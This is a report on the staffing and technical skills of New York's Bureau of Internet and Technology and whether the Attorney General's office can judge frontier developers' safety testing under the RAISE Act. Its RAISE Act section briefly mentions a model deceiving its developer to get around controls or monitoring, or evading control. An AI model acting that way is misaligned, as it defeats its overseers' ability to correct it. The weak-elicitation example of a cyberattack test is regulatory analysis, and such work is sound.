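# Technical expertise and staffing of New York's Bureau of Internet and Technology

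## The bureau, the RAISE Act and safety testing of AI models

The Bureau of Internet and Technology, part of the New York State Office of the Attorney General, investigates and sues technology companies, mainly over privacy, data security and online consumer deception. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General's office will also enforce the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which sets safety duties for developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. A new team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET Unit), will lead that work, with the bureau working alongside it. Several of the Act's duties concern tests that developers run on their own models, so the office will have to handle machine learning evidence as well as the company records and advertising typical of consumer cases.

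### The Attorney General and the bureau

Every US state has an attorney general, who is its chief legal officer. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *What Attorneys General Do*, their common functions include controlling the state's litigation, conducting investigations, giving formal legal opinions to state agencies, proposing legislation and acting as public advocates in fields such as consumer protection, antitrust and utility regulation. An attorney general can investigate a company, negotiate a settlement that changes how it behaves, or sue it on the public's behalf.

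New York's voters elect their Attorney General, currently Letitia James, who acts independently of the Governor. The New York Attorney General's Office says in its profile on the jobs site Idealist that it employs more than 1,800 people, including over 700 attorneys, and divides its legal work mainly among five divisions. The bureau belongs to the Division of Economic Justice, which brings cases against businesses. The job notice *Senior Counsel* (2020) lists the division's other litigation bureaus at that time as Antitrust, Consumer Frauds, Taxpayer Protection and Investor Protection.

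The bureau grew out of the Internet Bureau, which dates from Eliot Spitzer's time as Attorney General. Caitlin Halligan, who ran it in 1999 and 2000, described it in her *Questionnaire for Judicial Nominees* for the US Senate as a small unit that investigated and litigated online fraud and other internet cases. She spent about half her time on her own cases and some of the rest on policy. In 1999 the Internet Bureau worked with the office's investor protection staff on a report about online brokers, and Halligan also listed a letter that year on behalf of 17 state attorneys general about the federal rule on children's online privacy. That September, Spitzer told a meeting of New York businesses that the Internet Bureau would work with them on legal certainty, jurisdiction and privacy in electronic commerce, according to The Business Council's *At Annual Meeting, Spitzer outlines joint effort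 for e-commerce* (1999). A later story in the Southeast Missourian, *Spyware may be New York AG's next target*, gives December 2000 as the founding date, which cannot be right because the Business Council's article mentions the bureau in 1999.

The bureau's work widened as the technology developed. A copy of the office's *Internet Bureau* web page archived in 2013 lists child safety, privacy, consumer fraud, spyware, spam, discrimination and free speech among the subjects of its cases. The bureau also took complaints directly from the public and mediated disputes between consumers and online sellers. The page still used the old name in May 2017, but Kathleen McGee's *Prepared Statement* (2017), for her testimony to a congressional committee that October, lists her as chief of the Bureau of Internet & Technology.

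In July 2025, the New York Attorney General's Office described the bureau's current remit in a notice recruiting *Assistant Attorneys General*, the lawyers who handle the cases. The bureau enforces New York's privacy, data security and consumer protection laws online, along with the state's data breach notification laws. Data security law requires companies to protect personal data, and breach notification law requires them to give notice when it leaks. Consumer protection law governs what companies tell their customers, and McGee explained that a false claim about data security can be unlawful in the same way as a false claim about any other product. Some of the work rests on federal law. For example, the office has investigated tracking on children's websites with the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. Recent suits include one accusing TikTok of misleading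 the public about the safety of its platform and one against the insurers Allstate and National General over data breaches.

Much of this work is small in scale. McGee reported that the office received 1,300 breach notices in 2016, up 60 per cent on the year before. A company near Buffalo had misconfigured a web server, and 500 job applications with Social Security numbers appeared in Google's search results. After a tip, the office got the applications removed within days.

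Breach cases do require technical judgement. McGee told Congress that years of experience had taught the office to distinguish breaches that better security would have prevented from those that happened despite reasonable precautions. She was arguing against a federal law that would override the states, so she had reason to rate the office's skill highly. Still, she was claiming that the office could tell good security practice from bad, and the RAISE Act raises the same kind of issue about a much newer technology.

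### What the RAISE Act requires

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. They then adopted those changes in a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that alters a law soon after its signing. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. The amendment, *A. 9449*, repealed the December text and added a new Article 44-B to the state's General Business Law, so the office will enforce the March 2026 version.

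The Act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad, general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, if the model has some presence in New York. It places more duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes in detail how it tests for and limits catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need only publish a shorter report with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of establishing, or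 having good reason to believe, that one has happened. Large frontier developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay a levy towards the cost of oversight.

The RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

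A critical safety incident usually requires harm that has already happened, such as a death or injury after someone steals the model's weights (the numerical parameters learned in training). The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports may therefore be rare, and in an ordinary year enforcers will probably rely mainly on what developers write about their own testing.

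The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, registers developers, receives their incident reports and decides which reports to pass on to the Attorney General. *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reported that the ASSET Unit, which James announced on 17 November 2026, leads enforcement of the Act under Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the Division of Economic Justice. In *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026), James placed the unit in the same division and wrote that it would work closely with the bureau.

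The bureau is the only one of these bodies with a record of past cases. Hochul first proposed DIGIT in January 2026, according to the National Law Review, and announced its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, James announced the ASSET Unit and said hiring for it was under way (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, so only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties.

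### How a developer tests for a dangerous capability

The Act requires a large frontier developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations based on the results, and how it reviews those assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model. It does not specify which tests to run or what result is too dangerous. Developers usually assess these capabilities with dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a weapon or run a cyberattack.

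Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Its staff build 40 practice computer networks, each with a security flaw and a file hidden behind it. They give the model some hacking tools and one try at retrieving the file from each network. The score is the number of files it retrieves. Before the test, the developer set a threshold of 20 files in its framework, and a model that reaches it counts as able to mount a serious attack. Reaching the threshold triggers a safeguard, which requires the developer to block requests for help with attacks and reserve the model's full hacking ability for security firms it has vetted. The model retrieves 4 files, so the developer concludes that it is well short of the threshold and releases it without the safeguard.

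The timing of the threshold matters because a developer that chose it after seeing a model's score could set it just above that score, and a company with a launch date has some reason to do so. The Act also allows tiered thresholds. The same developer might add a rule that it won't release a model that retrieves 32 files until it has put the model's weights under tighter security.

A low score can come from a weak model or from a weak test. A model with one chance in ten of breaking into any of the practice networks on a single try will retrieve about 4 files on average, as in the example, if it gets one try at each. If it gets ten independent tries at each, its chance of breaking into a given network rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, and its average score rises to about 26 files. The same model is now past the threshold, and the developer must put the safeguard in place. Real attackers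 can try more than once, so the second figure is arguably the better guide to the danger.

Testers call the effort to draw out a model's full ability elicitation. It includes giving the model extra tries, better prompts, better tools and further training on the kind of task in the test. A score of 4 may also be falsely reassuring if the practice networks are much harder to break into than the systems criminals actually attack.

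The developer need not publish most of this. A transparency report has to contain only summaries of the assessments and their results. The developer may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. In the example, a short statement that the model retrieved 4 of 40 files and fell below the threshold could look complete to a reader who did not think to ask about the number of tries.

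Some failures would take no special skill to find. Anyone can check whether a company has a framework on its website. If the model had retrieved 22 files, and the developer had reported that score and released the model without the safeguard, a lawyer with no technical training could have found the problem by comparing the report with the framework. It is much harder to catch a developer whose paperwork is in order but whose test was too weak to find what the model can do. That takes someone who knows how a careful tester would have run the test, which records to ask for and, perhaps, how to run it again. Can the Attorney General's office judge such a test itself, or must it rely on others?

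## What official records show about the staff

The Attorney General's office gives no head count for the bureau in its recent recruitment notices, only one for the whole office. *Data Scientist* (2025), a job notice from November, lists over 2,000 staff across the state, and *Data Analyst* (2026) repeats the figure the following May. The office's Idealist profile gives "more than 1,800", which is probably an older number. The state's budget and payroll records may hold a figure for the bureau or for the Division of Economic Justice, and such a figure would be better evidence than job notices and press releases.

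A job notice shows the skills the office wanted, which may differ from those of the person it hired. Press releases often end by naming the staff who handled the case, but the office issues them only when it has something to announce. Together, these records give a fair idea of the kinds of people in the bureau but are much less useful for estimating how many there are.

### Lawyers

The office has treated the bureau chief's job as one for a trial lawyer. In March 2018 it advertised for an experienced litigator with at least ten years in the bureau's fields, who would supervise the lawyers and support staff and could also lead cases in court. It listed "technological acumen" alongside policy, legislative and supervisory experience, but did not explain the phrase or ask for a technical degree or any technical work. By February 2026, Kim Berger was chief and Clark Russell was deputy.

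Most of the lawyers under them are assistant attorneys general, and the office recruits them often. It published at least five job notices for the role between March 2023 and July 2025. *Assistant Attorney General for the Bureau of Internet and Technology in NYC* (2023) appeared in March 2023, and a second notice with the same title followed in November. The office published *Assistant Attorney General* (2024) a year later, another notice with that title in early 2025, and the July 2025 notice, which sought several lawyers at once.

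So many notices could mean that the bureau was growing, that lawyers were leaving, or both. At least some lawyers were leaving. In 2025 the car insurer Root paid a penalty over a data breach, and in *Attorney General James Secures $975,000 from Auto Insurance Company over Data Breach* the office credited four assistant attorneys general, two of whom no longer held the job. Root had discovered the breach in January 2021, about four years before the penalty. The office asks new lawyers to commit to only two years. A contested RAISE Act case could take as long as Root's, and a lawyer who had learned how developers test their models might leave before it ended.

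The office's November 2024 and July 2025 job notices required five years of litigation, strong writing and "an interest in technology and related legal issues". They listed an understanding of technology, privacy or data security only as a preference. A litigator who had never handled a technical case could therefore apply, although the office may well have chosen people who knew far more than the notices required. Neither notice listed AI among the subjects the bureau had recently investigated, but a November 2025 notice for a research analyst did.

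In July 2025, the New York Attorney General's Office offered the bureau's new lawyers between $83,594 and $178,463, plus $4,000 for working in New York City. It offered the same range that year in a notice for its Antitrust Bureau. The office evidently uses one pay scale for lawyers in at least these two bureaus, and it does not advertise a premium for lawyers who understand software. Salaries within the range presumably depend on experience.

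Some of the hiring rules would also reduce the number of specialists the office could hire. Its lawyers must be US citizens under the state's Public Officers Law, and they must be licensed in New York and live in the state or intend to move there. The office's recent notices for data scientists and analysts did not list a citizenship rule, which matters because machine learning specialists come from many countries. Location restricts technical hiring more. The office wanted the data scientist and research analyst it sought in November 2025 to work in or near New York City, with up to two days a week at home, so a model tester in San Francisco would have to move.

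### Analysts, detectives and mediators in the bureau

The bureau has always needed some people who are not lawyers, because it takes complaints from the public. In 2026 the office advertised a *Paid Internship w/Bureau of Internet & Technology* for a student to help the bureau's detectives, mediators and support staff handle complaints and enquiries and maintain its database. Detectives and mediators could help a consumer who had lost money to an online seller, but their usual work has little to do with judging a cyberattack test.

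The bureau's more technical staff are its analysts. In an undated notice from 2024 or earlier, the New York Attorney General's Office sought a privacy and data security analyst. The job required a bachelor's degree, and the office preferred experience in any one of three areas: programming in languages such as Java or Python, online privacy and data security, or social media research. Experience in social media research alone would have met that preference, so the notice does not show that the bureau hired a programmer.

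The *Research Analyst* (2025) notice describes the work in more detail. The salary was $68,315 plus $4,000, which is below the bottom of the lawyers' range. The analyst would report to the bureau's chief and deputy chief and concentrate on violent extremism on social media. AI was one of several topics on which the analyst would follow new laws and academic research. The office required "strong technology skills", which meant being able to manage large datasets in Microsoft Access and Excel, use legal research databases and search the internet well. Software engineering experience was a plus.

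That person could still do useful work under the RAISE Act. The duties include drafting subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony), evaluating what companies send back, and turning large factual records into reports that lawyers can use. An analyst with these skills could notice that a developer had skipped a test it had promised to run, but the job doesn't require the knowledge needed to recognise a weak test.

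In these notices from 2018 to 2026, the office sought lawyers, analysts and students, but never an engineer or a machine learning specialist for the bureau itself.

### Counting names in press releases

The staff credits in press releases offer a rough check on the bureau's size. The clearest from the past twelve months are from James's February 2026 lawsuit against the video game company Valve over "loot boxes", virtual containers that players pay to open for the chance of a valuable item. Townhall's *NY AG Letitia James Sues Video Game Maker Over Loot Boxes* reproduced the credits, which name five lawyers from the bureau, including the chief and deputy chief, and one data security analyst.

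One case is a very small sample, so the table adds three data breach settlements: the one with Root, one with a biotech company in August 2024 and one with a health care provider near Albany in October 2024. It counts each person once, even if they worked on several cases.

| Staff named | Valve suit, February 2026 | All four cases, August 2024 to February 2026 | Of those, already "former" when named |
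|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in the bureau | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Technology analysts in the bureau | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Data staff from elsewhere in the office | 0 | At least 6 | 2 |

The bureau therefore had at least five lawyers and one technology analyst in February 2026. If the two remaining lawyers from the Root case were still there, it had at least seven. The total of eleven names is a less useful measure of the bureau's size, because the Root case ran for years and some of the people on it may never have worked there at the same time.

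These are minimum figures, because they would miss a lawyer who spent the whole period on an investigation the office never announced, or one who joined in the spring of 2026. The bureau probably has several more lawyers than the nine counted. Seven of the nine rank below the deputy chief, and only two of those seven appear in more than one case. If the bureau had only a handful of lawyers, the same names would appear repeatedly.

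One analyst, Nishaant Goswamy, appears in the credits for three of the four cases, first as an Internet and Technology Analyst and later as a Data Security Analyst. The only other technology analyst credited had left by the time of the Root settlement. The bureau seems likely to have relied on one or two people for technical work at any given time. Four cases are limited evidence, though, and three of them were data breaches, where the office would naturally turn to the same specialist.

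The credits omit the bureau's detectives, mediators and support staff, and would not normally include an outside expert whom the office paid for advice. Republished press releases can also leave out names. Talk of the Sound's *NY AG Sues Valve Over Alleged Illegal Gambling in Popular Video Games* (2026) listed the same five lawyers as Townhall but left out the analyst. The credits for the October 2024 settlement also list only lawyers, but they too come from a republished copy, so they are weak evidence that no analyst took part.

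### Data scientists elsewhere in the office

The six data staff credited in the Root case belong to the Research and Analytics Department, which is part of the office's Executive Division and serves the whole office. A data analyst and a data scientist did the analysis under a deputy director and a director. The other two were a former director and a former deputy director, so the department had replaced both leaders during the case.

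The office requires much stronger technical skills of the department's recruits than of the bureau's staff. When it sought a data scientist for the department in November 2025, it wanted an advanced degree in a subject such as computer science, mathematics or economics, or a bachelor's degree with equivalent experience. It also required at least two years of demonstrated research ability and knowledge of programming languages such as Python and R. Candidates had to send a code sample instead of a writing sample. The office preferred candidates with experience in machine learning, including neural networks, the kind of model behind today's AI systems.

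The work is close to what a RAISE Act investigation would need. The data scientist helps lawyers decide what data to demand from a company, checks whether the data is reliable, and works out how uncertain the findings are. The job can include writing an expert report for a court and defending it under oath against questions from opposing lawyers.

In the hypothetical case, the developer's model retrieved 4 of 40 hidden files, below the threshold of 20. If the office obtained the test records, a data scientist could check the score and calculate how much of it might be luck. The model's real success rate on such networks is probably between about 4 and 23 per cent, so luck alone would not explain the gap between its score and the 50 per cent that the threshold implies. The data scientist could also see that the model had only one try at each network, and estimate its score with ten tries at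 each.

Other elicitation failures, such as a clumsy prompt or a missing tool, would be harder to spot from the numbers. Recognising them generally takes experience trying to get the best out of such models, which the office has not asked its data scientists to have.

The department's time is also limited. The office's examples of the department's work include a suit against a car lender, a review of the police response to protests, cases about opioids and the e-cigarette maker Juul, and a report on fake comments sent to the federal communications regulator. In May 2026 the office sought another data analyst, who might mainly support the chief economist of the Division of Economic Justice. That division will enforce the RAISE Act, so it can already expect some of the department's staff time, but according to the job notice, the economist works on markets and finance.

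The office has recruited a specialist to deal with an unfamiliar technology before. In May 2025 it published another *Data Scientist* (2025) notice, this time for cryptocurrency investigations. It wanted someone who understood smart contracts, the programs that move cryptocurrency automatically, and who could trace transactions and testify about them at trial. The specialist would report to both the Research and Analytics Department and the managers of the Investor Protection Bureau, which brings the cases. The office could do the same for AI by hiring a model evaluation specialist who reported to both the data scientists and the lawyers in charge of RAISE Act cases.

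The office expected to need outside help even with that specialist on staff. The specialist's duties included working with expert witnesses in data science, engineering and market structure on complex or novel cases. A similar hire for AI would probably reduce the office's dependence on outside experts but not end it, since an in-house specialist can ask experts the right questions and notice a poor answer.

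The most demanding machine learning job in these notices is *Director of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Analytics* (2024), which the office advertised in December 2024 for its Information Technology Bureau near Albany. It required ten years' experience in AI and data work, a strong background in machine learning and familiarity with large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots. The director would manage a new team of AI experts, data scientists and engineers who choose and build tools for the office's own staff. None of the listed duties involves investigating a company. The team could presumably lend someone to an investigation, but a person who knows how to choose a secure AI tool for lawyers may never have tested whether a model can break into a network.

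The table compares pay and machine learning requirements. The figures include the $4,000 for working in New York City where the office offered it.

| Post and date of notice | Part of the office | Advertised pay | Machine learning experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant attorney general, July 2025 | The bureau | $87,594 to $182,463 | Not listed |
| Research analyst, November 2025 | The bureau | $72,315 | Not listed |
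| Data analyst, May 2026 | Research and Analytics | $93,298 | Not listed |
| Data scientist for cryptocurrency, May 2025 | Research and Analytics, with Investor Protection | $111,988 | Not listed |
| Data scientist, November 2025 | Research and Analytics | $115,228 | Preferred |
| Director of enterprise AI, December 2024 | Information Technology | $137,895 to $151,988 | Required |

The office will pay an experienced lawyer up to about $30,000 a year more than the director who runs its AI systems. The data scientist who might defend an analysis of a frontier model in court would earn $115,228. AI companies compete for people who can test such models and almost certainly pay them more, though the state's notices do not show how much more. Some specialists may join the office anyway because they care about its public purpose or want enforcement experience, but it would be unwise to count on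 hiring several.

The office may be able to change pay more easily than the table suggests. It listed the cryptocurrency, data analyst and AI director jobs without a numbered state salary grade, which probably gives it some freedom to set their salaries. All three were also in the exempt class, so the office could fill them without a competitive civil service exam. It should therefore be able to create a model tester post fairly quickly if it has the money.

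### The ASSET Unit

The ASSET Unit is the office's clearest chance to add the missing skills. The unit will lead RAISE Act enforcement, develop policy proposals and provide technical expertise to investigations across the office, according to Fox-Sowell. FingerLakes1.com's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reported that the office was still building the team.

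Cristy Phillips, who leads the unit, moved there from a job as a lawyer. Neither report describes any technical background, so the expertise will probably have to come from the people she hires or borrows. Neither gives the unit's size or budget, or indicates whether it is looking for engineers, data scientists or more lawyers, so the promise of technical expertise is hard to judge. Hiring an experienced model tester would give the unit a skill that the office has not sought in any of the notices above, but hiring more litigators would not.

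The phrase "technical expertise" could also cover skills that have little to do with testing frontier models. Fox-Sowell listed the unit's areas of focus as consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety. The office has warned about investment scams that use AI-generated impersonations of celebrities. An expert who could trace those videos to their makers would be a sensible hire, but might know nothing about how developers test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

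The unit's other responsibilities include enforcing a law that requires chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, restrictions on harmful chatbot features for children that begin in June 2027, and laws against spreading intimate images, including those made or altered with AI. FingerLakes1.com also listed laws on data security, deceptive business practices and advertisements that use AI in place of human performers. Many of these cases suit the office's existing skills. For example, an investigator can test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user by sending it messages and recording the replies, without access to the company's internal research.

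These laws could take up much of a small team's time. They are likely to produce a steady flow of complaints from parents and victims, whereas few members of the public will complain that a developer did not test its model enough. Unless Phillips reserves some staff for frontier developers, the unit may work mostly on consumer cases, for which it has both the evidence and the experience.

Staff shortages are common in state AI work. Fox-Sowell cited a November 2026 report by an association of chief information officers in which 75 per cent of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56 per cent had no dedicated AI budget. The report covers how states manage AI within their own governments, so it is only loose evidence about an enforcement team. But a state that struggles to find people to oversee its own AI systems will probably also struggle to find people who can examine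 systems run by others.

The timing also makes hiring harder. The office announced the unit on 17 November 2026, 45 days before the RAISE Act takes effect. In 2025 it gave candidates about four weeks to apply for each of its two data scientist posts. If it had advertised a specialist post on the day of the announcement and allowed the same time, applications would have closed in mid-December, leaving about two weeks to interview candidates and check references before the new year. The office may have started recruiting earlier, and it can move people from the bureau or the Research and Analytics Department. Otherwise, the first people to read developers' frameworks and transparency reports for the Attorney General will probably be lawyers, with help from the analysts and data scientists already on the staff.

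## What past investigations show about who did the technical work

The office's past investigations are better evidence of its technical ability than its job notices, because they show what its staff found. The investigations described here depended on technical questions, such as whether an app encrypted its traffic properly or whether a website stopped tracking people who had opted out. Much of the office's enforcement does not depend on such questions. In 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update*, the office sent letters that effectively shut down 26 alleged online "sweepstakes casinos", which a lawyer can usually identify without testing software.

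These cases probably make the office look more capable and self-sufficient than it is. The office decides which investigations to announce, and it has little reason to publicise a test that found nothing or an analysis that went wrong. Its press releases rarely name consultants, so an investigation that looks like the work of its own staff may have had outside help. Some announcements also credit only the office as a whole, so it is unclear whether the bureau did the work.

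### Testing apps and websites

In 2018 the office looked for a security flaw in mobile apps without waiting for a breach. When someone types a credit card number into an app on a coffee shop's WiFi, encryption should stop others on the network from reading it. This only works if the phone has connected to the right computer, so the app must check a file called a certificate, which identifies the computer at the other end. If the app doesn't check it properly, an eavesdropper with a laptop and free software can pose as the company's server and read the card number, and the user will probably never know.

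The office tested dozens of apps that handled this kind of information. Apps from Western Union, Priceline, Equifax, Spark Networks and Credit Sesame had the flaw, and the five companies agreed to set up comprehensive security programmes. *NYS A.G. Underwood Announces Settlements With Five Companies* (Dissent, 2018), a blogger's repost of the press release, includes the staff credits. They list two assistant attorneys general and a deputy director of strategic initiatives, working under the bureau's chief and deputy chief, but no analyst or engineer. Either the lawyers ran the tests themselves or the office did not credit the person who did.

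Lawyers could plausibly have run them. Several teams of security researchers had reported the flaw in other apps in 2014, the Federal Trade Commission had brought a case over it that year, and free software could detect it.

The case is the closest precedent for a RAISE Act case about inadequate testing, because the office faulted the five companies for not testing their apps well enough. It could do so with confidence because the right test already existed and clearly showed whether an app would accept a false certificate. But in the hypothetical cyberattack test, a score of 4 out of 40 means little until someone decides how hard the developer should have tried to get a higher one.

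The office ran a similar exercise on websites in 2024. Most websites contain tags, which are snippets of code that make a visitor's browser connect to another company, often an advertiser. That company can then recognise the same browser on other sites. Many sites offer a control that is supposed to turn off the advertising tags. Over several months the office examined the tags and controls on a variety of sites and found 13 popular ones where some marketing or advertising tags stayed active after a visitor opted out. The 13 sites had a combined 75 million or so visitors in March 2024, according to the New York Attorney General's *Guide for Business on Website Tracking Technologies* (2024). The office did not publish how many sites it examined, so the guide can't be used to estimate how common the problem was.

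The most common cause was a failure to put tags in the right category. Opt-out software turns tags off by category, so it has no effect on a tag that is uncategorized or in the wrong category. Seven of the 13 sites had at least one tag like that. Several companies had mistakenly relied on privacy settings from providers such as Meta and Google. Many of those settings worked only in states with comprehensive privacy laws, and New York had no such law. Someone outside a company can see that a tag is still active after an opt-out, but often cannot tell why. The office asked the companies to investigate, and it probably learned some of the causes from them. All the companies fixed the problem.

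The guide also describes a mistake by the office's own staff. On one site, visitors had to move a slider and then click "Save Settings", which appeared in faded grey in a different part of the screen. The staff missed that step when they first reviewed the site. A tester who doesn't save the settings will find that tracking continues, and may conclude that the control is broken. Similarly, an AI model may fail a task only because the tester used it badly.

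The guide contains another hint that the office understands the limits of tests. It advised businesses that automated scanning tools can help, but that they should know which problems the tools can and cannot identify. A clean scan may just mean that the scanner was weak, and a low score on a dangerous capability evaluation may likewise reflect a weak test.

Both investigations looked for a fault, which is fairly easy to prove once found. One successful connection to an impostor shows that an app is insecure. A RAISE Act case about a weak test would instead start from a developer's report that its model could not do something dangerous. The office could try to disprove that report by giving the same model better tools or more tries and getting it to retrieve 20 or more of the 40 files. In the hypothetical case, the developer has released the model, so the office could buy access like any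 other customer. It would still have to obtain the practice networks, or build similar ones, and find someone experienced at getting models to do difficult tasks. Neither the app tests nor the website tests required anything like this.

### Analysing large sets of data

One of the office's biggest data projects was an investigation into who sent the more than 22 million public comments that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received before it repealed net neutrality rules in 2017. Those rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The office published its report in May 2021.

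The office concluded that nearly 18 million comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). More than 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal, on which a broadband industry group spent $4.2 million. Another 9.3 million supported the rules under made-up identities. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million of these, and the office did not identify the source of another group of more than 1.6 million.

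Sorting that many comments takes data skills, but sorting alone could not have settled the case, because a million identical comments may come from a legitimate campaign whose supporters all agreed to send the same text. To find out whether the named people had agreed, the office needed the companies' records. The broadband group had hired lead generators, firms that collect people's details by offering gift cards and prizes. Nearly all of these firms had invented the responses, and one had copied names from a data breach posted online.

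Three of the firms agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in total and to change how they ran such campaigns. 100 Percent Bronx's *Attorney General James Issues Report* (2021) gives the office's counts of fake comments as about 4.8 million for Fluent, about 329,000 for React2Media and more than 250,000 for Opt-Intelligence. Together they account for a little under two-thirds of the industry campaign's fake comments. A total that investigators can divide among named firms is much more convincing than an estimate based on writing style.

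The office has cited this report as an example of the Research and Analytics Department's work, so its data scientists probably did much of the counting. James also thanked the attorneys general of Colorado, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia, and the San Diego district attorney's office, for their help. The report is good evidence that the office can combine a very large dataset with internal company documents, which a RAISE Act investigation might also involve. But it appeared about four years after the comments, and a frontier developer would probably have replaced the model under investigation several times in that period.

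The bureau's 2022 investigation of "credential stuffing" depended more on knowing where to look than on calculation. Because people often reuse passwords, criminals use software to try logins stolen from one company on other companies' websites. Most attempts fail, but a million attempts can still get an attacker into thousands of accounts.

Staff spent several months watching online communities where people shared logins that attackers had already tried successfully. From thousands of these posts, they compiled a list of more than 1.1 million customer accounts at 17 online retailers, restaurant chains and food delivery services. The attackers had, in effect, done the technical testing, while the office noticed the evidence, gathered it and took it to the companies. That was still a considerable achievement, because when the companies investigated, they found that most of the attacks had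 gone unnoticed.

*New York Attorney General James Alerts 17 Companies to "Credential Stuffing" Cyberattacks* (Dissent, 2022) reproduces the credits, which name two lawyers, a technology analyst and a legal assistant from the bureau, as well as its chief and deputy chief. This is the clearest case of the bureau's own staff doing technical work over a long period. Even so, the companies helped the office determine how attackers had got past their safeguards.

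After the investigation, the office recommended bot detection, multi-factor authentication and passwordless login as highly effective defences when companies implement them properly. It also found many cases in which attackers had bought goods through a payment method that required no fresh check at purchase, such as re-entering a card number or security code. Finding gaps like these takes some understanding of how an attacker thinks, which would also help in judging a test of a model's hacking ability. However, SC Magazine's *NY investigation finds more than 1 million accounts compromised through credential stuffing* described investigators monitoring forums and reviewing posts, which is very different from breaking into a computer network.

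### Reviewing security after a breach

Data breach cases give the bureau regular practice in judging whether a company took reasonable precautions. National Law Review's *New York Attorney General Reaches $500,000 Settlement with Orthopedics Practice* (2026) reports, for example, that the orthopaedics practice OrthopedicsNY paid $500,000 over a 2023 breach that affected more than 650,000 patients and employees. The bureau usually settles such cases with an assurance of discontinuance, in which the company agrees to remedies and avoids a lawsuit. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the vision care company EyeMed presents the findings about the breach as the Attorney General's own.

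These settlements are good evidence that the bureau can turn a technical record into a legal case, but weaker evidence that its staff can work out for themselves how an intruder got in. After a breach, a company often hires a forensic firm to do that. Investigators can ask for the firm's findings, although companies sometimes withhold them as confidential legal advice. A settlement also means that no opposing expert has challenged the office's findings in court.

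The bureau can judge a company's security after a breach partly because many good security practices are widely known. Law360's *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach* reported in October 2026 that New York and Connecticut had accused a children's health network and its technology manager of failing to adopt "common" security measures. An investigator can compare a company's systems with published standards and with what similar companies do. Investigators have much less to compare a frontier AI developer's evaluations with, because only a few companies train frontier models and they don't all test them in the same way.

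### Chatbots and pricing algorithms

The office has tested AI models at least once. In autumn 2024 it asked several chatbots sample questions about voting and found that they often gave wrong answers. James published a warning on 1 November, four days before the presidential election. LI Life Politics' *AG Warns Voters of Using AI Chatbots for Election Information* gives two examples. Some chatbots gave the wrong registration deadline, so a voter might have thought it was too late to register when it was not. One said that Brooklyn voters could use any early voting site in the county, which is generally true elsewhere in the state, but Brooklyn voters must go to a specific site.

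This was a sensible test for a public warning because the office could check each answer against the election rules, and a single wrong answer about a deadline could keep someone from voting. But the alert left out the chatbots' names, the number of questions and the share of wrong answers, so nobody else could repeat the test or compare the chatbots.

Those details would matter a great deal in a RAISE Act case. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the number of tries matters, as it did with the practice networks. If an error appears in one answer in ten, a tester who asks 20 times has about an 88 per cent chance of catching it, against 10 per cent for a tester who asks once. The office may have asked its questions many times, but the announcement doesn't mention it. Checking the answers would also be harder in a RAISE Act case, because any careful person can look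 up a registration deadline, but it takes a specialist to tell whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work.

The office has come closest to examining a company's live algorithm in its 2026 inquiry into the grocery delivery company Instacart, but outside researchers did the testing. Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union recruited 437 shoppers in four cities and had them add items from a particular store to their baskets at the same time, according to Groundwork's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). Consumer Reports said the study revealed pricing experiments in which some customers could pay up to 23 per cent more than others.

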